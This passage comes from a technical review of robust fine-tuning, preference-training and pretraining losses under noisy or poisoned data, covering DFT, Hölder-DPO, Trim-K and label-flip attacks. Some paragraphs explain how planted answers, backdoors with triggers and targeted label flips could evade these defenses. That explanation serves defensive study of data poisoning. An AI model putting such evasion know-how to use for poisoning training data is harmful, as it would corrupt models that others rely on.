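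*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the second case a "confident conflict" and treats it as a main cause of forgetting. The method multiplies NLL by the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens, scaled between 0 and 1. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead varies α from token to token. Its method, DEFT, sets α to the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, which is near 0 when the model is unsure and near 1 when it is confident. The table shows the pull on a target token with probability 0.05 in two contexts.

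| Loss | 20 tokens equally likely, target included | Another token has the remaining 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| α = 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| DEFT | 0.82 | 0.06 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, where it scored 23.46 percent with NLL, 23.40 with Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, 35.84 at α = 1 and 36.55 with DEFT. They say Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning didn't help because confident conflicts are rare in this data. If so, the 12 points gained at α = 1 can't come mainly from rejecting false statements that the model confidently contradicts. Sharpening is a better explanation, since Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, and so does little to sharpen them.

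The text puzzles are the most direct test of learning something new, but their results were unstable. Qwen2.5-7B trained with NLL solved 35.20 percent in Li and colleagues' paper but only 0.78 percent in the rerun by Wang, Liu and colleagues. In the rerun, the same model reached 47.66 percent with Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning and 42.97 percent with DEFT. On the three other models, no loss got above 4 percent. Entropy-based weights may well help models learn new material better than the loss at α = 1 does, but we can't conclude that they beat NLL, because the NLL baseline differs by 34 points between the two papers.

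Entropy also doesn't show whether a confident model is right. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* notes that confident conflicts often involve specific entities or noise in the data. A training example that corrects an outdated name produces the same low entropy and low probability as one that inserts a false name. When the model knows nothing about a question, its entropy is high, so it learns a false answer at nearly full strength.

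According to *InfoSFT* (2026), an ideal weighting would compare the model's probability for a token with an expert's, and give extra weight where the expert's is high and the model's is low. The model's own predictions provide only the first of these probabilities. Hu and colleagues get some outside information by showing a frozen copy of the model the correct final answer and using its probabilities as weights. By Bayes' rule, a token that doubles the model's chance of reaching that answer gets double the weight. But for mathematics, they take the final answer from the training solution, so if someone planted a solution with a false result, the weights would favor the steps that lead to it.

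### Tests with errors inserted on purpose

Only a few tests add known errors to the data. In the most relevant one, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 5,000 multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, first with the original answers and then with some of them changed.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data, NLL | Clean data, α = 1 | Noisy data, NLL | Noisy data, α = 1 |
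|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |

When the data contained errors, scores fell by less than 2 points with the bounded loss, but fell to about the level of guessing among four options with NLL. On clean data, the 7-billion-parameter model gained only 5 points with the bounded loss, compared with 10 with NLL.

The collapse under NLL is suspiciously large, because Li and colleagues describe the noise as small, and a small share of random errors leaves the right answer the most common one. They don't give an error rate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does, and found that noise did much less damage under NLL, as measured by accuracy on movie-review sentiment and word overlap on questions about a passage.

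| Test with NLL | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

Llama-2-7B did better with 40 percent wrong answers than with 30 percent, so single results in this table can be off by 20 points or more. Still, accuracy did not collapse at 20 percent wrong answers in any of the four tests. The OpenBookQA result is evidence that a bounded loss can resist wrong answers, but it probably exaggerates the usual benefit. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also found that typing and grammar errors in the inputs did little harm and occasionally helped. The loss applies only to the answers, so the model never learns to reproduce those errors.

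Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, inserted noise and checked which tokens different weightings emphasized. Entropy-based weights put 55 percent of the noisy tokens in the top tenth by weight, where random weights would put 10 percent. Probability-based weights put 40 percent there, and the paper's own method, which compares the target token's rank with the rank expected from the model's uncertainty, put 26 percent. The paper describes probability-based weights as pushing hard on unlikely tokens. DFT does the reverse, so the 40 percent result probably has little bearing on it. The high figure for entropy is more worrying, because meaningless filler words also tend to leave the model unsure.

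*Error Norm Truncation* (2023) had earlier applied a similar idea to translation. It drops tokens with a large "error norm", the distance between the predicted probabilities and a prediction that puts all the probability on the target. For the target with probability 0.05 in the earlier table, the norm is 0.97 when 20 tokens are equally likely and 1.34 when the model is confident in another token, so a cutoff between these values drops the target only in the second case. The method improved robustness to untranslated sentences and shuffled words added to a million English–French sentence pairs, at noise levels from 10 to 50 percent.

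Reweighting can also help outside language. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), a combination of corruptions lowered simulated robots' success rates on two benchmarks by 12.9 and 17.8 points with standard fine-tuning, and by 6.8 and 9.8 points with reweighting. That method evaluates an action by what happened after it, which is information that token probabilities don't include.

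None of these tests involved an attacker, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoning. A planted answer can also avoid most of the discount, because fine-tuning computes each token's probability given the earlier tokens in the example. Once a harmful or false answer has begun, its later tokens may be predictable. The loss would then mainly discount the few tokens where the answer departs from what the model would have written.

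Those few tokens still matter because they determine whether the model starts the planted answer. If training moves only the target token's logit with a step size of 1, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 6 steps with NLL and 108 at α = 1. Starting from 0.1, it takes only 3 steps with NLL and 13 at α = 1. At α = 1, an attacker would therefore need many more planted examples or a more plausible opening.

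For a backdoor, the weights delay learning but do not change what the model eventually learns, because no clean example contains the trigger. A hard threshold is stricter, because a token with probability below 0.2 contributes no gradient. To get past it, the attacker would have to write a response in which every token is already fairly likely under the model, or rely on other training examples to raise the probability of the unlikely ones.

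## Preference-training tests with flipped comparisons

Researchers have built several robust losses for preference data with flipped comparisons, but in nearly all their tests they flip the comparisons at random. They have only recently tested defenses against an attacker who chooses which comparisons to flip.

### How a flipped comparison pulls on the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt x, let y₊ be the answer marked as better and y₋ the other one. DPO measures how far training has moved the model π from a frozen copy of its starting point, π₀:

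g = β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)]

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The logistic function turns g into p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the probability that the model gives to the recorded verdict. The loss is −log p, and its gradient for one comparison is

−β(1 − p)[∇log π(y₊|x) − ∇log π(y₋|x)]

Each training step raises the model's score for the marked answer and lowers its score for the other, with weight 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded verdict. Suppose the model assigns a 99 percent probability to one answer being better. The weight is 0.01 if the recorded verdict favors that answer and 0.99 if someone has flipped the verdict. The weight on a flipped verdict approaches 1 as the model's probability for the original verdict approaches 1.

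The model and its frozen copy are identical at first, so every preference label starts with a probability of p = 0.5. A loss that discounts improbable labels therefore doesn't stall at the start, whereas it would when predicting tokens from a large vocabulary. But the loss also can't discount flipped labels until the model has learned enough from the other comparisons to assign them a low probability.

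### Corrections for random flips

An early approach corrected for flips on average, without trying to find them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each verdict is flipped with the same known probability ε. If L is the DPO loss, their corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)·L(recorded verdict) − ε·L(reversed verdict)] / (1 − 2ε)

The expected value of the corrected loss equals the DPO loss on the correct verdicts. The correction changes the weight on each comparison from 1 − p to 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 40 percent, this adds 2 to every weight, including the weights on flipped comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on flipped comparisons, and it relies on the correct verdicts to outnumber them. Their error bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so at 40 percent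 it is five times as large as with no flips, and the method needs about 25 times as many comparisons to offset the increase.

In the main test, GPT-2 Large was trained to continue IMDb movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true scores. With 40 percent of the verdicts flipped, the average score after 1,000 steps was 0.99 with the correction and 0.88 with DPO. An older "conservative" loss, which takes a weighted average of the losses for the two possible verdicts, scored 0.83. The correction also beat DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which compares chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

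### A redescending loss

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, discount comparisons that the model finds implausible. Minimizing the DPO loss amounts to minimizing the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's distribution Q is from the data's distribution P. Like NLL, the KL divergence has no upper limit. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces it with the Hölder divergence, S(P, Q) − S(P, P), where

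S(P, Q) = φ(E_P[Q^γ] / E_Q[Q^γ]) · E_Q[Q^γ]

E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q, and γ is a positive constant. The function φ must satisfy φ(1) = −1 and φ(h) ≥ −h^(1+γ). They choose φ(h) = γ − (1 + γ)h. They also approximate one integral by an average over the training data, so that the loss for a comparison becomes

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ)

Differentiating this gives a weight of γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)². The table compares it with the other two losses.

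| Probability of the recorded verdict | DPO | Chowdhury and colleagues, ε = 40% | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.0006 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 0.0006 |

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that as the model's disagreement with a flipped comparison grows, the comparison's influence falls to zero under Hölder-DPO, but under DPO it stays bounded without falling to zero. Both results assume that the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded. They also say that the influence does not fall to zero under any earlier variant of DPO, which seems to be wrong for Dr. DPO (2024). Dr. DPO weights each comparison by a power of p, the probability the model gives to the labelled preference, divided by the average of that power over the data. Their proof takes this average over the flipped comparisons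 alone. If the average covers all the data, as it does in the Dr. DPO loss, the influence does fall to zero.

At γ = 2, the setting in most of their experiments, the loss is −3p² + 2p³. The losses for a verdict and its reverse always sum to −1, which meets the symmetry condition of Ghosh and colleagues. Random flips at any rate below one half therefore leave the best model unchanged. But, as with absolute error, the best model gives the majority verdict a probability of 1. At γ = 1 the best fit is the same as DPO's, which gives the majority verdict a probability of 60 percent when the split is 60–40.

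### Estimating how many verdicts are wrong

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flipped comparisons, without any verified data. If flipped comparisons have almost no influence, the model is in effect fitting only the clean share of the data, 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's distribution by a scale factor ξ, solve for the value that fits best, and take 1 − ξ as the estimated contamination. For N comparisons,

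ξ = (Σp · Σp^γ) / (N · Σp^(1+γ))

The method then flags that share of the comparisons, starting with the lowest p. If eight of ten comparisons have p = 0.9 and two have p = 0.1, the estimate at γ = 2 is 18 percent, close to the 20 percent that look wrong.

The formula assumes that the trained model assigns high probability to correct verdicts and low probability to flipped ones. If instead five verdicts have p = 0.9 and the other five are toss-ups with p = 0.5, the estimate is 13 percent even if nobody made a mistake.

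Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on the movie-review task with 10,000 comparisons, after removing pairs with similar scores. This removes most comparisons that could go either way, which makes the assumption easier to meet. Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every flip rate from 10 to 40 percent, and its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to about 20 percent. The table gives results at 40 percent, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

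| γ | Average score | Estimated share flipped | Flagged comparisons that were flipped | Flipped comparisons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The estimated share depends heavily on γ, and a developer who doesn't know the true share can't tell which value is right. The ranking of methods is also uncertain. Hölder-DPO beat Chowdhury and colleagues' correction here, but that correction had scored 0.99 in their own version of the same task.

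Detection of flipped comparisons was nearly perfect on Golden HH, an edited version of Anthropic's data, with two models of 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in that data set, so a model can probably learn to recognize GPT-4's style, which makes every flipped comparison stand out. The largest models tested had 8 and 12 billion parameters and trained on multilingual conversations with 40 percent of the comparisons flipped. A GPT-4 judge preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the reference answers 63.1 percent of the time with Hölder-DPO, 60.6 percent with Dr. DPO and 58.0 percent with DPO. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 64.7, 62.0 and 60.2 percent, respectively.

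Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to the original HH-RLHF data, with no added flips, and it estimated that about 25 percent of the verdicts were wrong. Removing the flagged comparisons raised the win rates of all the methods they compared, and DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. The method may therefore be more useful as a filter than as a loss for a developer who can train twice.

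### Dropping the comparisons that matter most

An attacker who picks which verdicts to flip can do more damage than random errors. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) limit the damage without trying to identify the wrong verdicts. Their analysis covers log-linear models, in which a frozen network turns each prompt and answer into a list of features ψ, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature.

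Let v be the difference between the features of the marked answer and those of the other. The DPO gradient is then −β(1 − p)v. Flipping the verdict changes v to −v and p to 1 − p, so the gradient becomes βpv. The difference between the two gradients is

βpv + β(1 − p)v = βv

A flip shifts the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the probability p, so the shift is the same at every point in training. The vector's length, β‖v‖, is also the same whichever answer is marked as better. A developer can therefore compute this length before training, even from data that somebody has already tampered with.

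Trim-K Robust-DPO ranks all comparisons by this length, drops the K highest and trains on the rest. K should be at least the number of flips an attacker could make. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives each of the top K a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where r is its rank. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the weights rise from 0.09 for the most influential comparison to nearly 1 at the cutoff.

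Yang and colleagues split the error in the gradient into two parts. One is the bias from dropping clean comparisons, which is there even without an attack. The other is the effect of flips among the comparisons that remain. If there are N comparisons with lengths s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … and δ is the greatest length kept, the bounds are

clean bias ≤ (Kδ + s₁ + … + s_K)/N

surviving attack ≤ Kδ/(N − K)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have length 1, the rest have length 0.2, and K is 100. The bounds are 0.12 and 0.022. Without a defense, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by at most 0.1, so the guarantee for Trim-K is weaker than the one for plain DPO. This holds for any set of lengths, because the bound on the clean bias includes the undefended shift, (s₁ + … + s_K)/N. The actual clean bias can be much smaller than its bound, so whether trimming helps depends on the data.

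### Results against three kinds of flips

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a data set drawn from Reddit, with 384 features from a small frozen text model. Yang and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the comparisons in three ways: at random, by choosing those with the greatest lengths, and with a targeted attack they designed. This attack chooses flips whose combined effect on the gradient holds the model at the attacker's chosen parameters.

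The table shows the KL divergence between each model and one trained with DPO on clean data, computed over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means no difference, but the divergence doesn't measure answer quality. Some versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters.

| Method | Random flips | Greatest lengths | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
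| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it drops, but against targeted flips it did worse than no defense. The 48,000 comparisons it removed included only 42 percent of the targeted flips, and nearly 28,000 of them were clean. As a result, the flipped share of the data fell only from 30 to 25 percent. Most of the improvement against this attack came from the penalty, and trimming added little.

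Chowdhury and colleagues' correction was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted flips, which violate its assumption that errors are independent.

With no attack and K set to zero, Trim-K is identical to DPO. When Yang and colleagues left K at 48,000 on clean data, the distance was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for the softer version. With the penalty alone, the distance on clean data was 0.069, which is larger than the distance random flips caused for plain DPO.

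A further test repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three data sets. The verdicts in the third, UltraFeedback, are based on scores from an AI model. The distances in this test cover only two candidate answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Data, 30% targeted flips | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
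| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

When the attacker flipped only 5 percent of the comparisons, the penalty did more harm than the attack. Plain DPO was 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean model, while DPO with the penalty was 0.023 to 0.039 away.

Setting K too high did harm mainly when Trim-K was used without the penalty. With 20 percent of the HH-RLHF verdicts flipped, raising K from zero to 32 percent of the data increased Trim-K's distance from 0.082 to 0.110, but with the penalty the distance stayed at about 0.063. Yang and colleagues also tried choosing the K that gave the model closest to one trained on clean data, which a real defender would not have.

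None of these experiments trained a full language model. In a deep network, the shift from a flip changes as the parameters change, so lengths computed at the start go out of date. Yang and colleagues tested a small nonlinear network with eight hidden units. Under targeted flips, Trim-K alone again did worse than DPO, with a distance of 0.297 compared with 0.213. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.115, and also recomputing the lengths every 500 steps brought it to 0.106.

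### Implausible comparisons and influential ones

Hölder-DPO treats comparisons as suspect when the trained model assigns them low probability, while Trim-K does so when they could change the model most, regardless of their probability. Trim-K keeps a flipped comparison between two nearly identical answers because its v is small, and the flip does little harm. If the two answers are very different, Trim-K treats the flipped comparison as suspect even when the model has learned to predict the flipped label.

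Coordinated flips are the harder case for Hölder-DPO. If an attacker flips most of the verdicts on one topic, the model learns the flipped pattern, and the loss then discounts the correct verdicts that contradict it. Yang and colleagues found that targeted flips moved Dr. DPO, which also gives less weight to implausible comparisons, almost four times as far from the clean model as they moved plain DPO. They suggest the same explanation for this result, but they did not test Hölder-DPO.

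### When a minority disagrees

A flipped comparison and a sincere minority opinion can look the same in the data, and the lower bound of El-Mhamdi and colleagues comes from this ambiguity. Fujisawa and colleagues say that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and filters out minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language but potentially harmful where people are forming opinions, and in those cases they recommend methods that protect underrepresented groups.

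Sincere disagreement is common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of the pairs in the first data set and 24 percent in the second. In a hand-checked sample, over 75 percent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14 percent of the sampled disagreements in the first data set and 24 percent in the second.

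The comparisons that Hölder-DPO removed from HH-RLHF suggest that it discards sincere judgments. In two published examples, users asked how to take cocaine and where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. Both candidate answers gave some help, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count these preferences as flipped because the other answer was more helpful. But HH-RLHF is also meant to capture harmlessness, and the annotators chose correctly by that standard.

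Ordinary training also loses some of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority verdicts, and it gave one answer an average probability of 0.66 of being better even when most annotators had called the pair a tie, compared with 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner. Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 loses more, because the best-fitting model gives the majority's choice a probability of 1 even when annotators split 70–30. Trim-K doesn't favor the majority in this way, because both verdicts on a pair have the same length and it drops both or neither.

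Information about who gave each verdict can help separate the two cases. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates how reliable annotators are while allowing different groups to have different correct answers, so a consistent minority doesn't automatically count as careless. Annotators' reasons are another clue. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), people who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive highlighted largely the same words as evidence, which suggests different thresholds more than inattention. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release each annotator's verdicts, as the makers of the HelpSteer2 data set now do. If a data set contains only one pooled verdict per comparison, neither a robust loss nor a filter can recover the disagreement behind it.

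## Pretraining tests with random noise and gradient clipping

Global gradient clipping is the usual limit on outliers in large pretraining runs. It scales down the batch's average gradient, so a bad example's share of each step stays the same. In controlled experiments, random noise hardly affected the average loss of small models, but some kinds of noise made training fail even with clipping.

### Clipping limits the step, not the outlier's share

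Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, 99 have gradients of length 1 that point the same way, and the last has a gradient of length 1,000 at a right angle to them. The average gradient then has length 10.05 and points almost entirely in the outlier's direction. The table shows the average's two components with a clipping limit of 1.0.

| Method | From the 99 ordinary examples | From the outlier |
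|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.99 | 10 |
| Global clipping | 0.099 | 0.995 |
| Per-example clipping | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With global clipping, the outlier still contributes ten times as much to the update as all the other examples together. The model takes a small step in the wrong direction, and the ordinary examples lose nine tenths of their effect on it.

An outlier can also be too small to trigger clipping. In a batch of 128, one gradient of length 100 contributes a vector of length 0.78 to the average. If the other gradients mostly cancel, as they tend to late in training, the average stays shorter than the clipping threshold of 1.0 and the outlier keeps its full effect.

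Most large runs use a version of the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so the step's length differs from the clipped gradient's. But like clipping, Adam works from the batch average, so it can't reduce one example's share of that average.

### How developers handle bad batches

In recent training reports, clipping rarely takes effect. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. With the limit set at 1.0, clipping took effect on about 1.5 percent of steps in the first phase of training and 0.5 percent in the second. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used the same limit, and clipping took effect on 0.16 percent of steps once training had settled. On all other steps, these models trained on the plain mean of the gradients.

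Developers take stronger measures against loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. The OPEN-1B developers skipped five steps whenever the gradient's length before clipping exceeded 5. This happened twice in more than 80,000 steps, at lengths of 5.78 and 6.88. A typical step used about 4.7 million tokens, so if one odd document triggered a skip, millions of tokens of ordinary text were skipped with it.

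Other developers respond to a spike by going back to an earlier copy of the model. *COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had about 20 spikes during training. Each time, the developers returned to a copy from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. *K2-V2* (2025) did this only for wide, harmful spikes and let brief ones pass.

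Skipping a batch resembles trimming, but the batch may not contain bad data. *K2-V2* attributes spikes largely to aggressive learning rates and to Adam's running estimates lagging behind the gradients. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) notes that data can also cause spikes, but through an interaction between particular batches and the model's current state. Gradient length also gives little warning of a spike. For K2-Horizon, it was clearly related to the chance of a spike only over the preceding ten steps.

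None of these measures trims or caps the loss on an individual token or document. An experiment in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) comes closer to a trimmed loss by ignoring high-loss tokens. Ignoring as few as 0.2 percent of tokens removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Adding trainable scale factors to the network's normalization layers substantially reduced the spikes, which suggests that the problem was more in the network than in the data.

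New clipping rules also aim mainly at stability. *CAST* (2026) compares several rules by counting the steps on which the gradient's length before clipping was more than twice its recent median. The paper's own method had 1 such step in 4,500, compared with 6 for AdaGC and 75 for ZClip, and it also had the lowest validation loss. But smooth training doesn't show that a model has resisted bad data, because consistent bad data can produce smooth gradients too.

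*Reactive Optimizers* describes OPAL, a system that revises its own training rules during a run, and includes a small test in which four stretches of random images and labels were inserted into CIFAR-10. The first two stretches lowered OPAL's accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points, about as much as they lowered the accuracy of fixed optimizers. OPAL tried damping the loss, then clipping, and finally added a gate that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean batches. This kind of gate can work when bad data arrive together, but if the same noise were spread evenly, every batch would contain some of it and none would stand out.

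Developers can also filter by loss before training starts. A small language model scores each web page, and the developer drops pages with high perplexity, which is e raised to the average NLL per token. Filtering this way avoids the slow start of a redescending loss because the scoring model is already trained. However, it also flags any page unlike the scoring model's training data.

### Random noise with almost no effect on average loss

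Ru and colleagues measured the effect of garbled text left in the pretraining data. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a filtered collection of about 8 billion tokens, and added random tokens until these made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the data. They drew the noise from the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and made about 100 of them more frequent to imitate real garbled pages.

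At 5 percent noise, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2 percent, and at 20 percent noise it rose by about 1 percent. Training never collapsed, and the loss kept falling. Part of the increase arose because the models trained with noise were trained on less clean text in the same number of steps, and the gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with noise did slightly better than the model trained without it.

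They also trained a 774-million-parameter model with 5 percent noise. After 100,000 steps its loss was 2.83, compared with 2.82 for the clean model.

Their explanation assumes that clean text and noise never share a context. After a few garbled tokens, the context shows that the text is noise, so the model can spread its probability over the whole vocabulary without changing its predictions for clean text. Ru and colleagues apply the same reasoning to multilingual models.

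The model can't memorize this much noise either. At 5 percent noise, the data contains about 420 million noise tokens, each with up to 15.6 bits of randomness, for a total of roughly 6 billion bits. The smaller model's parameters hold only 4 billion bits, even at 32 bits each. Ru and colleagues saw the loss on the noise fall very slowly during training, which fits this estimate.

A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the model is equally useful. Ru and colleagues froze each model and trained a small classifier on its outputs for four text classification tasks, three on sentiment and one on topics. They also tested a version with 5 percent "Gaussian" noise, in which most tokens came from a narrow band of about 2,000.

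| Pretraining data | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% random noise | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% random noise | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% random noise | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5% Gaussian noise | 69.78 | 71.08 |

Random noise made no clear difference even at 20 percent. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with the linear classifier, even though it had raised the loss on clean text less than random noise did. The drop came mostly from one task, detailed sentiment ratings, and disappeared when the classifier was a small neural network. The information was apparently still in the model's outputs but harder to extract. This is some evidence, though weak, that noise can do damage that doesn't show up in the pretraining loss.

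### Inserted noise that makes training diverge

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found a less reassuring result in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the data mixture for Meta's Llama 4 and used global gradient clipping at 1.0 in every run. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps. Without noise, no run diverged at any model size.

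Instead of adding separate pages of noise, they mostly inserted random tokens between the words of clean documents. In their tests with a 540-million-parameter model, three properties of the noise stood out:

- Noise drawn from fewer distinct tokens caused more divergence. The sets ranged from 5 tokens to the full vocabulary of 200,000.
- Inserting noise between clean tokens was worse than overwriting clean tokens with it.
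- The choice of tokens hardly mattered. Very common tokens and tokens that never occurred in the clean data did about equally badly.

Larger models diverged more often under the most harmful type of noise, five tokens inserted at random, and depth mattered much more than width. Widening a 10-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect, while deepening a model from 5 to 35 layers (1.1 to 2.5 billion parameters) made it far less stable. The 35-layer model diverged in 15 percent of runs with only 5 percent noise.

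Three of the 20 runs with 5 percent noise diverged, compared with none of the 20 runs without noise. This result is weak evidence by itself, because if the noise made no difference, three failures among 40 runs would all fall in the noisy group about one time in nine. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence. In a separate set of runs with the 540-million-parameter model, no run diverged at 30 percent noise and all 20 diverged at 70 percent.

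Clipping probably failed to help because every batch contained about the same share of noise, so no single step was unusual and the problem built up over many steps. Zhang and colleagues traced the instability to the attention logits, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. If these become very large, the model attends to one token and ignores the rest. Training on noisy data became unstable when the largest attention logit exceeded about 1,800 at step 1,000, compared with about 4,000 for clean data with too high a learning rate. A developer can therefore use the largest logit to tell whether noise or the learning rate is causing the instability.

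Cleaning the data was the most effective remedy, since noise raised the loss on clean tokens even in runs that remained stable. When cleaning wasn't possible, changing the network helped. QK-layernorm, which rescales the two vectors whose product gives each attention logit, eliminated every divergence in the 540-million-parameter tests, including at 70 percent noise.

### Why the two studies disagree

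Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Ru and colleagues to the type of noise. Ru and colleagues drew noise from the whole vocabulary and kept it separate from clean text. When noise sits between clean words, it shares their contexts, and the model has to predict the next real word from a sentence repeatedly interrupted by noise, so the assumption behind Ru and colleagues' explanation no longer holds.

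The learning rate may also matter. Zhang and colleagues used a peak of 0.0185, with a scaling method that lowers the rate for wider models. In its standard form, this method would give most layers of the 35-layer model a rate of about 0.0023, nearly four times the 0.0006 that Ru and colleagues used. In the comparisons of noise type and model size, the rate stayed close to its peak because the schedule was designed for 15 trillion tokens and the runs stopped after about 5 billion. Clean runs did not fail at these settings, so noise was necessary for the failures, but the high rate probably made the runs more sensitive to it. Developers who use a lower rate or QK-layernorm should see fewer failures.

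The type of noise also determines whether a robust loss could detect it. Suppose a model has learned how often noise occurs but can't predict where. The table shows the NLL for a noise token and for a real word that would have a probability of 0.1 in clean text.

| Inserted noise | Share of tokens | NLL of a noise token | NLL of the real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary of 200,000 | 5% | 15.2 | 2.4 |
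| Full vocabulary of 200,000 | 55% | 12.8 | 3.1 |
| Five tokens | 5% | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Five tokens | 55% | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Noise from the full vocabulary is easy to recognize by its loss, but noise from only five tokens is not. At 55 percent noise, the five-token noise has a lower loss than the real word, so trimming would remove real words first. The gradient of the plain-probability loss, 1 − p, would be more than twice as large for the noise token as for the real word. These losses are therefore worst at detecting the kind of noise that most often made training diverge.

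### How damage grows with the poison rate

Halder and colleagues measured how clean performance declines as the share of planted text increases. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text from the C4 collection, again with global clipping at 1.0. The planted examples were short chats in which the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times. The assistant replied with gibberish made from 256 random bytes in one version and with a French translation of English text in the other. They inserted the chats at random positions among the clean documents and measured the poison rate ε in tokens.

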